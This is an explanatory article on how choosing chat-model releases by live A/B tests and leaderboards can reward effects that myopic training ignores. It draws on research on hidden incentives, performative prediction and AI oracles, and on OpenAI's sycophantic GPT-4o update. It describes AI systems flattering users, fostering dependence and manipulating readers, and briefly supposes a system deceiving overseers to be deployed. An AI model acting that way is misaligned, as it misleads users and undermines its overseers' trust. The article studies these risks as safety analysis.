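# Choosing Which AI Model Version to Release by User Tests and Leaderboards: What the Choice Rewards and How Strongly

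## Training a model and choosing a version to release

In release selection, an AI developer compares several trained versions of a model, called candidates, and picks one to release to the public. The developer looks at how users rate each candidate's answers, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, how many users come back, and where each candidate ranks on a public leaderboard such as LMArena. For a chat model, a program like ChatGPT that replies to written messages, these measurements help decide which of several very similar systems millions of people will use.

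Most of this is ordinary product testing, but developers choose among models differently from how they train them. Training mostly scores the answer itself, while a test on live users also reflects how the answers affected the people who read them.

### From raw text to a chat model

A language model is a list of numbers, billions of them in large systems, used to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Pretraining gives those numbers their first useful values. The developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, and at each point a computer works out whether raising or lowering each number slightly would have made the correct next word more likely. It then shifts every number a little in the better direction. Any procedure that takes many small steps like this, each raising a training score, is called gradient training.

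After pretraining, a model writes fluent text but is a poor assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Two later stages, together called post-training, teach it to answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both stages. The company wrote it after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, continues gradient training on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. The second, reinforcement learning, needs no ideal response to copy. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the developer's scoring system rates them, and a training update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones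 less likely.

The ratings come from what OpenAI calls reward signals. The company considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (its published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, and changing the weights can change which answer gets the higher rating. Suppose there are two signals, correctness and user approval. A blunt answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, while an agreeable answer to the same question scores 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for approval, the blunt answer wins, 0.80 to 0.74. With equal weights, the agreeable answer wins, 0.80 to 0.65, and training would move the model toward agreeable answers instead of blunt ones.

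### Why one project yields many candidates

Besides reward weights, a developer can vary the example answers, the mix of prompts, the length of each training stage and the random order in which the examples arrive. Each combination produces a somewhat different model, and nobody can tell from the settings alone how that model will behave in conversation, so developers try different combinations. OpenAI often tests many minor adjustments to the training process independently, then combines them into a single updated model, which it evaluates for launch. It released five major updates to GPT-4o this way in the year after the model arrived in ChatGPT in May 2024. Even when only one new model reaches the end of the process, the developer still has to choose between it and the version already in service.

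Developers can't use the training score to choose which candidate to release. Two candidates trained with different weights in the training score have learned to do well on different scores, so ranking them by either score would favour the candidate trained on it. The score is also only a stand-in for what developers care about, which is how the model does with real people. Developers therefore look for evidence outside training. Some comes from fixed sets of test questions and hands-on trials by staff, and the rest comes from users, mainly in two ways.

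An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the versions. OpenAI runs small A/B tests late in its review of a candidate version, using measures that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A common usage measure in the industry is the return rate, the share of users who come back within a set time, such as a day or a week.

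An arena ranking is a leaderboard based on votes from visitors to a site like LMArena. Each visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. A statistical formula turns many such votes into a ranking.

### Changing a model versus keeping one

Suppose a developer has two candidates, A and B, which share a pretrained model but went through reinforcement learning with different weights. During A's training, a prompt asks whether to quit a steady job and open a café. The model writes a warm, encouraging reply that doesn't mention rent. The scoring system gives the reply a low mark, and the update shifts the model's parameters slightly, making it a little more likely to mention rent when it next gets a similar prompt. Training alters an existing model through updates like this one.

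Months later, both candidates are finished. The developer gives A to 10,000 users and B to another 10,000. After a week, 4,000 of A's users and 4,300 of B's have come back, so the developer releases B and shelves A. This step is release selection. It determines which model the public gets but doesn't change either model's parameters, so B still answers the café question as it did before the test.

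So release selection can only pick from the candidates that training has already produced, and cannot teach them anything. It also takes each candidate whole. The extra 300 returning users may have liked B's shorter answers, its better memory for details, or some habit that nobody at the company thought to look for. The developer can release B without knowing which of these it was, and users then get that trait along with everything else in B.

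*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an inner loop of several learning runs and an outer loop that uses their outcomes to judge which way of learning works best. For chat models, the inner loop trains one candidate, and the outer loop compares finished or partly trained candidates and keeps the best. In the paper's experiments, a program ran the outer loop automatically at short intervals. At an AI company, people run it weeks or months apart and can overrule the scores. The structure is the same, but these differences affect how strongly the outer loop influences the models.

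### The worry about systems that answer questions

Concern about how AI answers affect their readers is older than ChatGPT. In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pointed out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that such a system still affects the world through its answers, even though it seems unable to do much harm without hands, money or internet access. An answer can change what readers believe, what they do next, or how they rate the following answer. The changes an answer causes after it is given are its downstream effects. If the system's reward depends on these effects, an answer that produces the rewarded effects can score higher than one that informs the reader.

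Armstrong and O'Rourke model the extreme case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence. They assume that at least one of its possible outputs would lead its keepers to release it, which would earn it the maximum reward, so it always picks such an output. They reasoned that a design that works under these deliberately pessimistic assumptions will also work for weaker systems. They also thought that very weak manipulative oracles already existed, such as news aggregators that feed readers stories that match their existing views.

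A simpler version of the problem can arise without a sophisticated system. A small experiment used 26 invented companies whose profits react to published forecasts. Each company earns 70% of what it would have earned without a forecast, plus 60% of whatever profit the system forecasts. Suppose a company would have earned 6. If the system forecasts 6, the company earns 7.8 and the forecast is wrong. If the system forecasts 10.5, the company earns 4.2 plus 6.3, or 10.5, and the forecast is right. Rewarding a system for the accuracy of its published forecasts therefore favors 10.5, although that is 75% more than the company would have earned without a forecast. No one has lied, but the forecast came true because people read it.

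This problem is worse when the AI can choose its wording. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), discussing Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, explains that an oracle rewarded for answers that come true may choose phrasing that helps them come true. Someone who asks about future dangers wants a warning that people heed, so that the danger never arrives, but that warning would be scored as a failed prediction.

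Armstrong and O'Rourke's first remedy was to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, an automatic system hides the answer, waits to see how events turn out, and scores the prediction. On all other occasions the reward is zero, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers. When they trained a small network this way on the 26 companies, its forecasts converged on the profits the companies would make if nobody read a forecast (6, for the company above). The forecasts are therefore still wrong when people do read them.

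### Myopic training as a remedy

Their second design lets people read the oracle's answers but restricts it to a short list of permitted answers. It also requires the reward to be episodic, meaning that each answer earns credit only for its own result and not for anything that happens many questions later. This condition matters more here than the design itself. Without it, the oracle might give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous in combination.

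The general form of this condition is myopic training, which scores each answer only on its immediate result and gives no credit for later consequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, set out the difference from ordinary reinforcement learning precisely. An ordinary learner favours the action with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

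where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the actions after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Myopic training sets γ to zero. Only r₀ survives.

For example, a student might ask a model for help with an essay. If the model explains the mistakes so that the student can find them alone next time, the student rates that answer 0.8 and the next three answers 0.7 each, because the student needs them less. If the model rewrites the essay without explanation, the student rates that answer 0.6 but comes to rely on the model and rates the next three answers 0.9 each. With γ at 1, the ratings total 2.9 for the explanation and 3.3 for the rewrite, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the rewrite, even though it makes the student more dependent on the model. Myopic training uses only the first ratings, 0.8 and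 0.6, so it favours the explanation.

The online essay *Partial Agency* argues that gradient training on one example at a time has some of this short-sightedness built in. Suppose a network gives a slightly less accurate answer to one question, and this makes the next question much easier. The gain comes on the second question, so the update that follows strengthens whatever parts of the network answered that question, including parts that did nothing to make it easier. The parts that did make it easier are only penalised, for the loss on the first question. Over time, they should lose influence to parts that simply answer as well as they can. The essay presents this as a rough intuition and allows an exception when the same parts happen to make the second question easier and also answer it.

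The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates short-sightedness with a button that gives a reward of +1 in the present episode (one self-contained round of the task) and −10 in the next. A system that looks ahead leaves the button alone. The hope is to build systems that reliably press it, because deceiving involves the reverse trade, accepting some loss now by behaving well to get a larger reward later. A system that never makes that trade has no motive to deceive. The same reasoning applies to slowly cultivating a user, where the reward also comes later.

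Myopic training has limits, which its proponents acknowledge. It shapes which behaviour earns reward, but the post on the button stresses that it does not guarantee a system whose own reasoning is short-sighted. It also does not discourage behaviour that earns its reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. If a user prefers the answer that matches their beliefs, that answer gets a high score at once, so shortening the horizon does not help. What counts as immediate is also a choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an oracle that names the stock likely to do best over the coming week and is rewarded at the end of it. The reward is episodic, but the oracle's answer can still push up the price of the stock it names.

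Within these limits, the reinforcement learning that OpenAI describes for ChatGPT is fairly close to myopic, probably more for convenience than for safety. Each rating applies to a single response. Even a thumbs-up records what a user thought of an answer at the time, and is little evidence of whether they were better informed or more dependent a month later.

An A/B test can run long enough to measure part of that. A user who returns the next week does so partly because of what the model told them this week, and the return rate counts the visit whatever the reason. In toy experiments, Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer loop to a myopic learner could bring back behaviour that sacrifices present reward for future reward. A commenter on another forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, made a similar point about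 population-based training, which trains many models side by side and copies the best performers. The commenter noted that this method explicitly rewards performance across episodes.

A company that picks a chat model every few months is a much cruder selector than those algorithms. Does its choice still depend on the consequences that myopic training left out? If so, how strongly do a few such choices shape the model, compared with the vast number of small adjustments that training makes between them?

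## Why choosing by results can reward what myopic training ignores

Myopic training can discourage a habit that release selection rewards. Suppose a model sometimes ends a reply by hinting at something interesting it could explain another time. Users find this slightly annoying and rate the same reply 0.78 with the hint and 0.80 without it, so each training update makes the hint a little less likely. The hint also brings some users back the following week, but the update happened long before that, and its score did not include return visits.

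Training rarely removes a habit like this completely, and some candidates keep more of it than others. If 43% of users return within a week to a candidate that hints often, and 41% return to one that seldom does, a developer who chooses by return rate releases the one that hints often.

Myopic training updates a model on each answer's immediate score, but a live test compares whole candidates on a result that reflects everything that raised it. Choosing a release by live test can therefore reward downstream effects that myopic training ignores. Some of these effects may be harmful, and others may be useful, such as a habit of asking better questions.

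This can happen without the model wanting anything. In the example, the model's hints reach the public because the developer happened to keep the version that had more of them. *Open Problems with Myopia* raises the separate possibility that a system might value its own deployment and behave deceptively to get it.

### Whether the benefit returns to the same candidate

Choosing whole models by their results doesn't always have this effect. *Partial Agency*, an essay by Abram Demski, describes two routes by which a network's parameters affect its score. The route it calls legitimate is a better answer to the current question, and the one it calls illegitimate is an answer that makes later questions easier. Gradient training on one example at a time improves the score through the first route only. A commenter argued that evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the best members of a population,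 would tend to improve it through the second as well, but later withdrew the argument.

Choosing by results does not always reward a model for making later questions easier. Suppose 100 models all answer the same stream of questions. Ten of them give a slightly worse answer to the first question, which makes the second question easier for all 100. The ten score lower on the first question and gain no advantage over the other ninety on the second, so a procedure that keeps the best scorers will drop them.

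In an A/B test, each user usually stays with one version while the test lasts. If a candidate changes its users in ways that improve its later results, that candidate gets the benefit and its rivals don't. In an arena ranking, a visitor will probably compare two other models next time, so a lasting change in the visitor's taste helps every model whose answers suit it. Influencing a visitor gives a model an advantage over the others only if the effect occurs between reading the answer and voting on it.

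*The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay in the same series as *Partial Agency*, describes a similar contrast between two methods of statistical reasoning. One weighs whole hypotheses against the evidence, and release selection resembles this method. The other makes many small updates that spread through a network, which saves computation but loses accuracy.

Krueger and colleagues built small environments to find out when an outer loop rewards long-term effects. In these environments, a learner could make its own later tasks easier or better rewarded.

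### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed, hidden and pursued. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's measured performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance would produce, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* an incentive if it actually behaves that way. A learner may not pursue even a revealed incentive, because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because other gains outweigh it.

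Their example is a news site that judges its recommendation system by how accurately it predicts clicks. Some kinds of readers are easier to predict than others, so driving away the unpredictable ones would raise accuracy. A myopic learner won't respond to this incentive because it never gets credit for who visits next. But if the site adds an outer loop that compares several recommenders after they have been running for a while, the comparison may favor those that drive unpredictable readers away, even though the site still measures only accuracy.

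Hiding an incentive from a system does not rule out the behaviour. A recommender with no incentive to change its readers' tastes may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this to a system with an incentive to keep tastes fixed, since people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument. They worry that engineers often don't know their training method is hiding an incentive, and so may reveal it to the system by changing the method for an unrelated reason.

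### A test with predictions

In the first experiment, a learner with no inputs predicts two random numbers at each step. Its loss, or penalty, is the squared error of its predictions. Both numbers vary around zero, so the best prediction for each is zero.

However, a prediction above 0.5 for the second number fixes the first number at zero on the next step. Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.25 to the average squared error on the second number. Suppose the first number, when it isn't fixed, produces an average squared error of 1, as the second does. A learner that always predicts zero then has an average loss of 2 per step. A learner that keeps the second prediction just above 0.5 gives up some accuracy on that number to make the first easier to predict, and its average loss is about 1.25.

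Gradient training shouldn't produce this trick, because at any one step the second prediction has no effect on the error in the first number. The update therefore depends only on the extra 0.25 and moves the prediction back towards zero. A learner passes the test if its prediction ends up near zero and fails to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5.

### A test with actions

The second experiment adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Here a learner plays against its own past self. At each step it either defects or cooperates, and its reward depends on that action and on what it did one step earlier:

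| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last step** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last step** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the present step by 1/2, from 0 to 1/2 after a cooperation and from −1 to −1/2 after a defection. But it also lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always defects therefore settles at −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates settles at 0. Over ten steps that begin just after a cooperation, the learner that always defects earns 1/2 once and −1/2 nine times, for a total of −4.

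In this test, cooperation counts as failure. It represents any sacrifice made now to create a more rewarding situation later, such as accepting a slightly lower rating today to make a user easier to please next week. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner myopically (γ = 0), so it should learn to defect. If it mostly cooperates, something in the procedure has revealed the long-term incentive to the learner.

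### Adding an outer loop

Most of the experiments used population-based training as the outer loop. After each interval of T training steps, this method ranks the learners by performance and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to their settings. In the two tests, the setting was the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the parameters. The ranking used only the loss or reward on the last step of each interval.

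Engineers use this method because it improves results. In experiments on Atari video games, *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) found that a population of 20 to 40 was enough for strong and consistent gains, with diminishing returns beyond that. The paper also compared copying only the parameters, only the settings, or both. Copying good parameters alone gave some improvement, but copying both worked best. Copying parameters also matters for hidden incentives because it passes a habit on directly, whereas an outer loop that adjusts only settings can favour a habit only by making it more likely to develop.

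The ordinary learners in Krueger and colleagues' two tests passed without an outer loop, almost never acting on the hidden incentive, but often failed when population-based training was added. In the second test, run with 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, they failed only when the population was large enough and the intervals between the outer loop's steps were short enough. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to act. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner that does very well by looking ahead, which the outer loop then copies.

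The passing and failing runs used the same performance measure and the same myopic training rule inside each learner. Only the outer loop differed, and it revealed an incentive that had been hidden.

### Why one step can be enough

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms, the first of which is the outer loop's longer time scale. If the outer loop compares learners after ten steps, each learner's result on the tenth step depends partly on what it did on the ninth. An update based on one step at a time leaves out that effect, but the comparison includes it.

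That can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training also produced cooperation when the interval was a single step. The second mechanism is a correlation between a learner's present policy (the rule by which it picks its actions) and the state that its earlier actions produced. If one learner has cooperated for some time and another has defected, the cooperator earns 0 at the next step and the defector earns −1/2, so the outer loop ranks the cooperator higher. The cooperator would have earned 1/2 by defecting at that step, but the outer loop compares learners in the different states their earlier actions produced, not different actions in the same state.

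Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces a second learner with a copy of it. On the next step the copy also earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had been cooperating, but the original defector earns −1/2, because it follows its own defection. By the reward table, both defectors earn −1/2 on the step after that, while the three cooperators still earn 0. The outer loop then copies a cooperator, and within a few more steps all five cooperate again, because defecting raises a learner's reward for only one step.

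Two further experiments isolated the mechanisms. In one, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than one, as expected from the first mechanism.

The other experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Its discount was zero, so it too was meant to be myopic. But a Q-learner tends to repeat its last action, so most of its defections follow defections and most of its cooperations follow cooperations. Its estimates therefore compare the −1/2 from defecting after a defection with the 0 from cooperating after a cooperation more often than they should, and cooperation can look as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner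 ended up cooperating most of the time. This happened only when it started just after a cooperation, with one made-up record of a defection rewarded with −1/2. Otherwise it always learned to defect. The correlation between successive actions can therefore lead a myopic learner to cooperate without an outer loop, though much less readily than an outer loop does.

The second mechanism matters for release selection because it doesn't need a long measurement. Suppose a developer runs an A/B test for two weeks but compares only the thumbs-up rate on the last day. Users rating a candidate that day have already used it for thirteen days, and if it has led them to expect praise or to check its answers less often, their ratings will reflect that.

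### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next, which raises that learner's rank and lowers the cooperator's. This deliberately recreates the situation of the 100 models that all benefit from the sacrifice of ten.

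This works only if there are enough copies and they do not influence one another. If there are more copies than steps in the outer loop's interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison.

In both tests, context swapping reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners. It was least effective with a small population and a short interval. With 10 learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still reached as much as 20%. Context swapping also worked on Q-learning, where no run ended with mostly cooperative behaviour.

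### The news site

The two tests are so simple that a learner is almost certain to find an incentive once an outer loop reveals it. To see whether the same thing happens in a less artificial setting, Krueger and colleagues built a crude model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and a small network predicts which article that reader will click. The site puts the predicted article at the top, and the reader clicks an article according to their interests.

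Each visit then changes the audience in two ways. Readers of that type become more or less likely to visit, in proportion to their interest in the top article. Their interest in that article's topic also rises, to mimic the finding that people tend to believe claims they have seen before. The network trains only to predict clicks and gets no reward for changing readers, but both changes can make clicks easier to predict.

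The researchers ran 20 trials both with and without an outer loop. Each trial had 20 networks, each with its own copy of the site. Every ten steps, the outer loop ranked the networks by accuracy and replaced the worst with copies of the best, without adjusting any settings. Of all their experiments, this comes closest to release selection, because the outer loop only chose among models that ordinary training had produced.

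The outer loop made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the mix of reader types and the readers' interests shift faster, and the interests shifted further overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of reader.

Greater accuracy might by itself lead a recommender to change its readers more, so the researchers compared the amount of change at equal accuracy. Networks with the outer loop changed their readers less than networks without it when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong networks can exploit the opportunity that the outer loop reveals. A developer who watches only accuracy could miss the extra change, since it comes with good scores.

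The model's rules guarantee that recommendations change readers, so it can't show that this happens on real news sites. It shows that an outer loop can increase a change that already occurs. The result held only when the starting mix of readers was close to even and the mix changed faster than the readers' interests.

Context swapping failed here. It had no significant effect on how quickly or how far the readers changed when the outer loop was used, and it mainly made learning harder when the outer loop was absent. Krueger and colleagues had doubted that it suited this environment, because the copies of the site come to have different audiences as they drift apart, and a network that has adapted to one audience may do badly with another. A developer who swapped users between chat models could have the same problem, since people used to one model may respond differently to the next.

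### Stable points and optimal points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the same contrast a mathematical form. It studies "performative" predictions, which change the thing they predict. In one of its examples, a bank estimates that an applicant has a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people generate once model θ is in use. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

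PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

The model θ appears twice in this formula, once as the predictor and once as the cause of the data. *Partial Agency* describes these two routes. Developers usually handle changing data by retraining. They release a model, collect new data, and then release the model that fits the new data best. Each round treats the latest data as given, so it improves θ as a predictor but ignores its effect on the data.

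If this process settles, it settles at a *performatively stable* point, a model that fits the data it produces so well that retraining on that data returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* point is a model with the lowest performative risk, which takes into account the model's effect on the data. In general these are different models.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic fits a site that tells readers how likely they are to enjoy an article. Suppose 70% of a certain group would enjoy it if the site gave no hint, and that every 10 points by which the forecast exceeds 50% persuade another 2% of the group to enjoy it. (A second group has the mirror-image figures, so one group is enough to follow the calculation.)

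The site first forecasts 70%. That is 20 points above 50%, so 74% of readers enjoy the article. The site retrains and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% enjoy it. It then forecasts 74.8%, and 74.96% enjoy it. The forecasts approach 75%, the stable point, where forecast and result agree.

Now compare it with a forecast of 83.3%, which is 33.3 points above 50%. This persuades another 6.7%, so 76.7% enjoy the article. The forecast is too high, but the readers have become slightly more alike and so easier to predict. With squared error as the loss, the average loss has two parts. If p is the share of readers who enjoy the article and f is the forecast, the loss is

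p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The first part measures how unpredictable the readers are, and the second measures how far the forecast misses. The figures come out as follows:

| Forecast | Readers who enjoy the article in live use | Loss on old records, gathered under the 75% forecast | Loss in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1944 | 0.1833 |

The exaggerated forecast scores worse on old records. If each forecast goes to its own group of readers, the exaggerated one scores better, and no other forecast beats it. Retraining would never lead to the exaggerated forecast, because each round compares models on readers whom an earlier model has already influenced. An A/B test between the two forecasts that picks the lowest live loss would choose the exaggerated one.

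An optimal model can still mispredict how its own readers will respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes more generally that the optimal model need not have the lowest loss on the data it produces. Here, the site forecasts that 83.3% of readers will enjoy the article, and 76.7% do. If an engineer noticed this and lowered the forecast to 76.7%, the forecast would become less persuasive, and further corrections would bring the site back to 75%.

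### Learning and steering

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) splits performative risk into two parts. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. The performative risk of θ equals its loss on the present data, D(φ), plus the change in its loss when the data shift from D(φ) to D(θ). Lowering the first part is called *learning*, or predicting people better as they are, and lowering the second is called *steering*, or moving people towards behaviour the model predicts better.

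The exaggerated forecast has a loss of 0.1944 on present data, worse than the 0.1875 of the model in use. Steering then lowers its loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833, which more than offsets the poorer prediction. A live test measures only the combined effect. An offline test on old records measures prediction alone, so a developer with both results can estimate how much of a candidate's live advantage came from changing people.

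Chat developers mostly care about ratings and return visits rather than squared errors, but *Performative Power* (2022) notes that the distinction between learning and steering applies to optimisation objectives in general. A chat model can raise its return rate by serving needs people already have, or by giving them a new habit of consulting it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and optimal points are close if the loss function has certain smoothness and curvature properties and if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that this guarantee can be too weak to be useful, and that a stable point can even be the worst model available.

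A version of their example uses a single number θ as the model. Releasing it produces an outcome z = 0.6θ, and the loss, where lower is better, is θ²/2 − θz. For any given z, the best model is θ = z, so retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.6, then 0.36, and so on towards zero. But in live use z depends on the model, so the loss is θ²/2 − 0.6θ² = −0.1θ². This loss rises from −0.1 at the start to −0.036 after one round and approaches 0, its highest possible value. Each round of retraining fits the latest data perfectly but leaves the developer worse off.

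This gives developers a legitimate reason to compare models by their live results, even if they have no wish to influence users. Miller and colleagues observe that a developer can search for the optimum without understanding how models change people, by releasing various models and measuring how each does, as long as the performative risk has only one local minimum. They add that such searches are typically quite slow, and propose first estimating how releases affect the data and then using that estimate to choose a model. This needs fewer trials, but it makes the steering explicit, since the developer would be calculating how people will change and choosing a model accordingly.

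The optimum is best by the developer's measure but may or may not be best for users. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted collisions don't happen, as intended. A tutor that students return to because they are learning more has also changed its users. The mathematics does not distinguish these effects from an induced dependence.

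### What carries over to chat models

Most of the differences between the toy experiments and a company's choice of model make the effect weaker at the company. Population-based training copies parameters over many rounds, and it caused failures only with large populations and short intervals. A chat developer compares a few candidates a few times a year. Between rounds, months of gradient training can also weaken any habit that lowers the immediate score. These experiments don't show how much a handful of rounds can do.

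The toy learners could also reach the long-term behaviour easily. In the test with actions, a single number set each learner's probability of defecting, and the researchers drew its starting value at random, so about half of the learners began by cooperating more often than not. Chat models may not start so close to long-term behaviour, and an A/B test can't select a habit that makes users more dependent over several weeks if no candidate has it. Candidates are more likely to differ in simple habits, such as flattery or the hints in the earlier example, than in an elaborate strategy that unfolds over months.

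The rewards in the action test were also generous, since cooperating lowers the reward by 1/2 now and raises it by 1 on the next step. Real downstream effects may be much smaller than the immediate ones, or they may favour the same behaviour, as when a better answer today also brings users back. When the two agree, the outer loop adds little that training wouldn't have favoured anyway.

Perdomo and colleagues' theory of performative prediction makes a different simplifying assumption, that releasing the same model at two different times produces the same data. But people remember earlier conversations, and a habit may take months to form, so a two-week test measures users who are still changing. The test may miss a slow effect completely, and it may overstate a quick one if users enjoy a new style at first and then tire of it.

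In one respect, though, companies are better placed to select for downstream effects than the toy outer loops were. Those loops judged a learner by its result on a single step in one environment, where luck can easily decide the ranking, whereas a company averages over many users. With 100,000 users on each version and a return rate of about 40%, a real difference of one percentage point is more than four times the typical variation due to chance. An effect too small to notice in a single conversation can therefore decide which version the company releases.

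## Live user tests and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Whether such an effect decides a release depends on which results the company compares and how long it tracks its users. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case, because the company published an account of what went wrong and employees gave reporters their own accounts.

### How a live test runs

The developer compares the version already in service with one or more candidates. It selects a small share of its users, and a program randomly assigns each of their accounts to a version. A common method is to scramble the account's identifier into a number that determines its group, so the account gets the same version at every login. Users usually don't know that a test is under way.

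One group stays on the existing version. Chatbot use rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the model, such as school holidays or a rival's new product. These affect every group alike, so they cancel out when the developer compares the groups.

The test runs for days or weeks. A few users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and others get two answers to one message and pick the better one. The company also logs how many messages each user sends and on which days they come back. Ratings come only from users who choose to click, and dissatisfied users who leave stop rating, but the usage logs still include them.

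At the end, the developer averages each measure over each group. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes the software industry's usual rule of extending a change to everyone only if the metrics go up. It likens this to reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, where the company keeps changes that score 1 and drops those that score 0. The comparison fits a company that strictly follows its metrics.

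Users in such a test often react to more than the model. The developer may also have changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation) or the way the product remembers earlier chats. These changes are frequent. The essay counts 92 changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in October 2025 alone.

### What falls inside the test

Myopic training counts only r₀, the reward for the present answer. Now let r₀ stand for a candidate's results on the first day of a test, r₁ for its results on the second, and so on. A developer who adds up the results of a 14-day test compares candidates by

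r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₃

Only the first 14 days count, and they count equally. An answer given on the first day can help its candidate for 13 more days, while one given on the last day can help for only a few hours.

The quickest effect is on mood. A user who feels clever after one answer may rate the next one higher. Trust and habit take longer to form, but a user who starts opening the chatbot every morning will raise the daily return rate well within two weeks. The figures look the same whether users trust the model because it has been right or because it has always agreed with them.

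A live test misses anything that happens after its last day. If someone stops checking the model's medical advice in week two and takes a wrong dose in week ten, after the test has ended, the results still count them as a satisfied returning user. The test also misses effects on other people. If the chatbot encourages a man to send his sister an angry letter, his visits raise the candidate's score, but the effect on his sister isn't measured.

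Rare harms can also be missed in an average. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 10,000, that would be about seven people. If a candidate model made all seven worse and they talked to it for hours every day, its usage figures would improve slightly.

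### When the choice of measure decides

Suppose a developer gives candidates X and Y to 50,000 users each for 14 days. Many of them ask for help with a job interview. X replies with a full list of likely questions and a good answer to each. Y gives the five likeliest questions and suggests a practice round the next day. The results are as follows:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Positive share of rated answers | 86% | 83% |
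| Users who return within 14 days | 26,000 (52%) | 27,000 (54%) |

With 5,000 rated answers per candidate, the gap in ratings is about four times the typical variation due to chance, and the gap in return rates is about six times. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either gap, but a developer would release X based on ratings and Y based on return rates.

A developer who uses both measures has to decide how much weight to give each. X leads by 3 points on ratings and Y by 2 points on returns, so Y wins if a point of return rate counts for more than 1.5 points of rating. The weight is a business judgement that the test can't settle, and a company that sells subscriptions has an obvious reason to give return rate a high one.

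Neither measure shows which version was better for the job seekers. Y's users may have come back for a good reason, because practice taught them more than a list would. Or they may have come back because Y held back questions it could have given at once. To find out, the developer would have to ask people weeks later, after the test had ended, how their interviews went.

### Which measures companies use

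*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that such tests probably measure mainly return rates and other signs of engagement, since helpfulness is harder to measure and less directly tied to earnings. That is an inference about the whole industry, but there is firmer evidence for ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of the product, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. He recalled that some colleagues objected because they didn't see why usage should matter. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

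People often return to a product because it helps them, but they also return when using it has become a compulsion, and a developer can't distinguish the two cases from the return rate alone. In defence of the measure, OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times reporters that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

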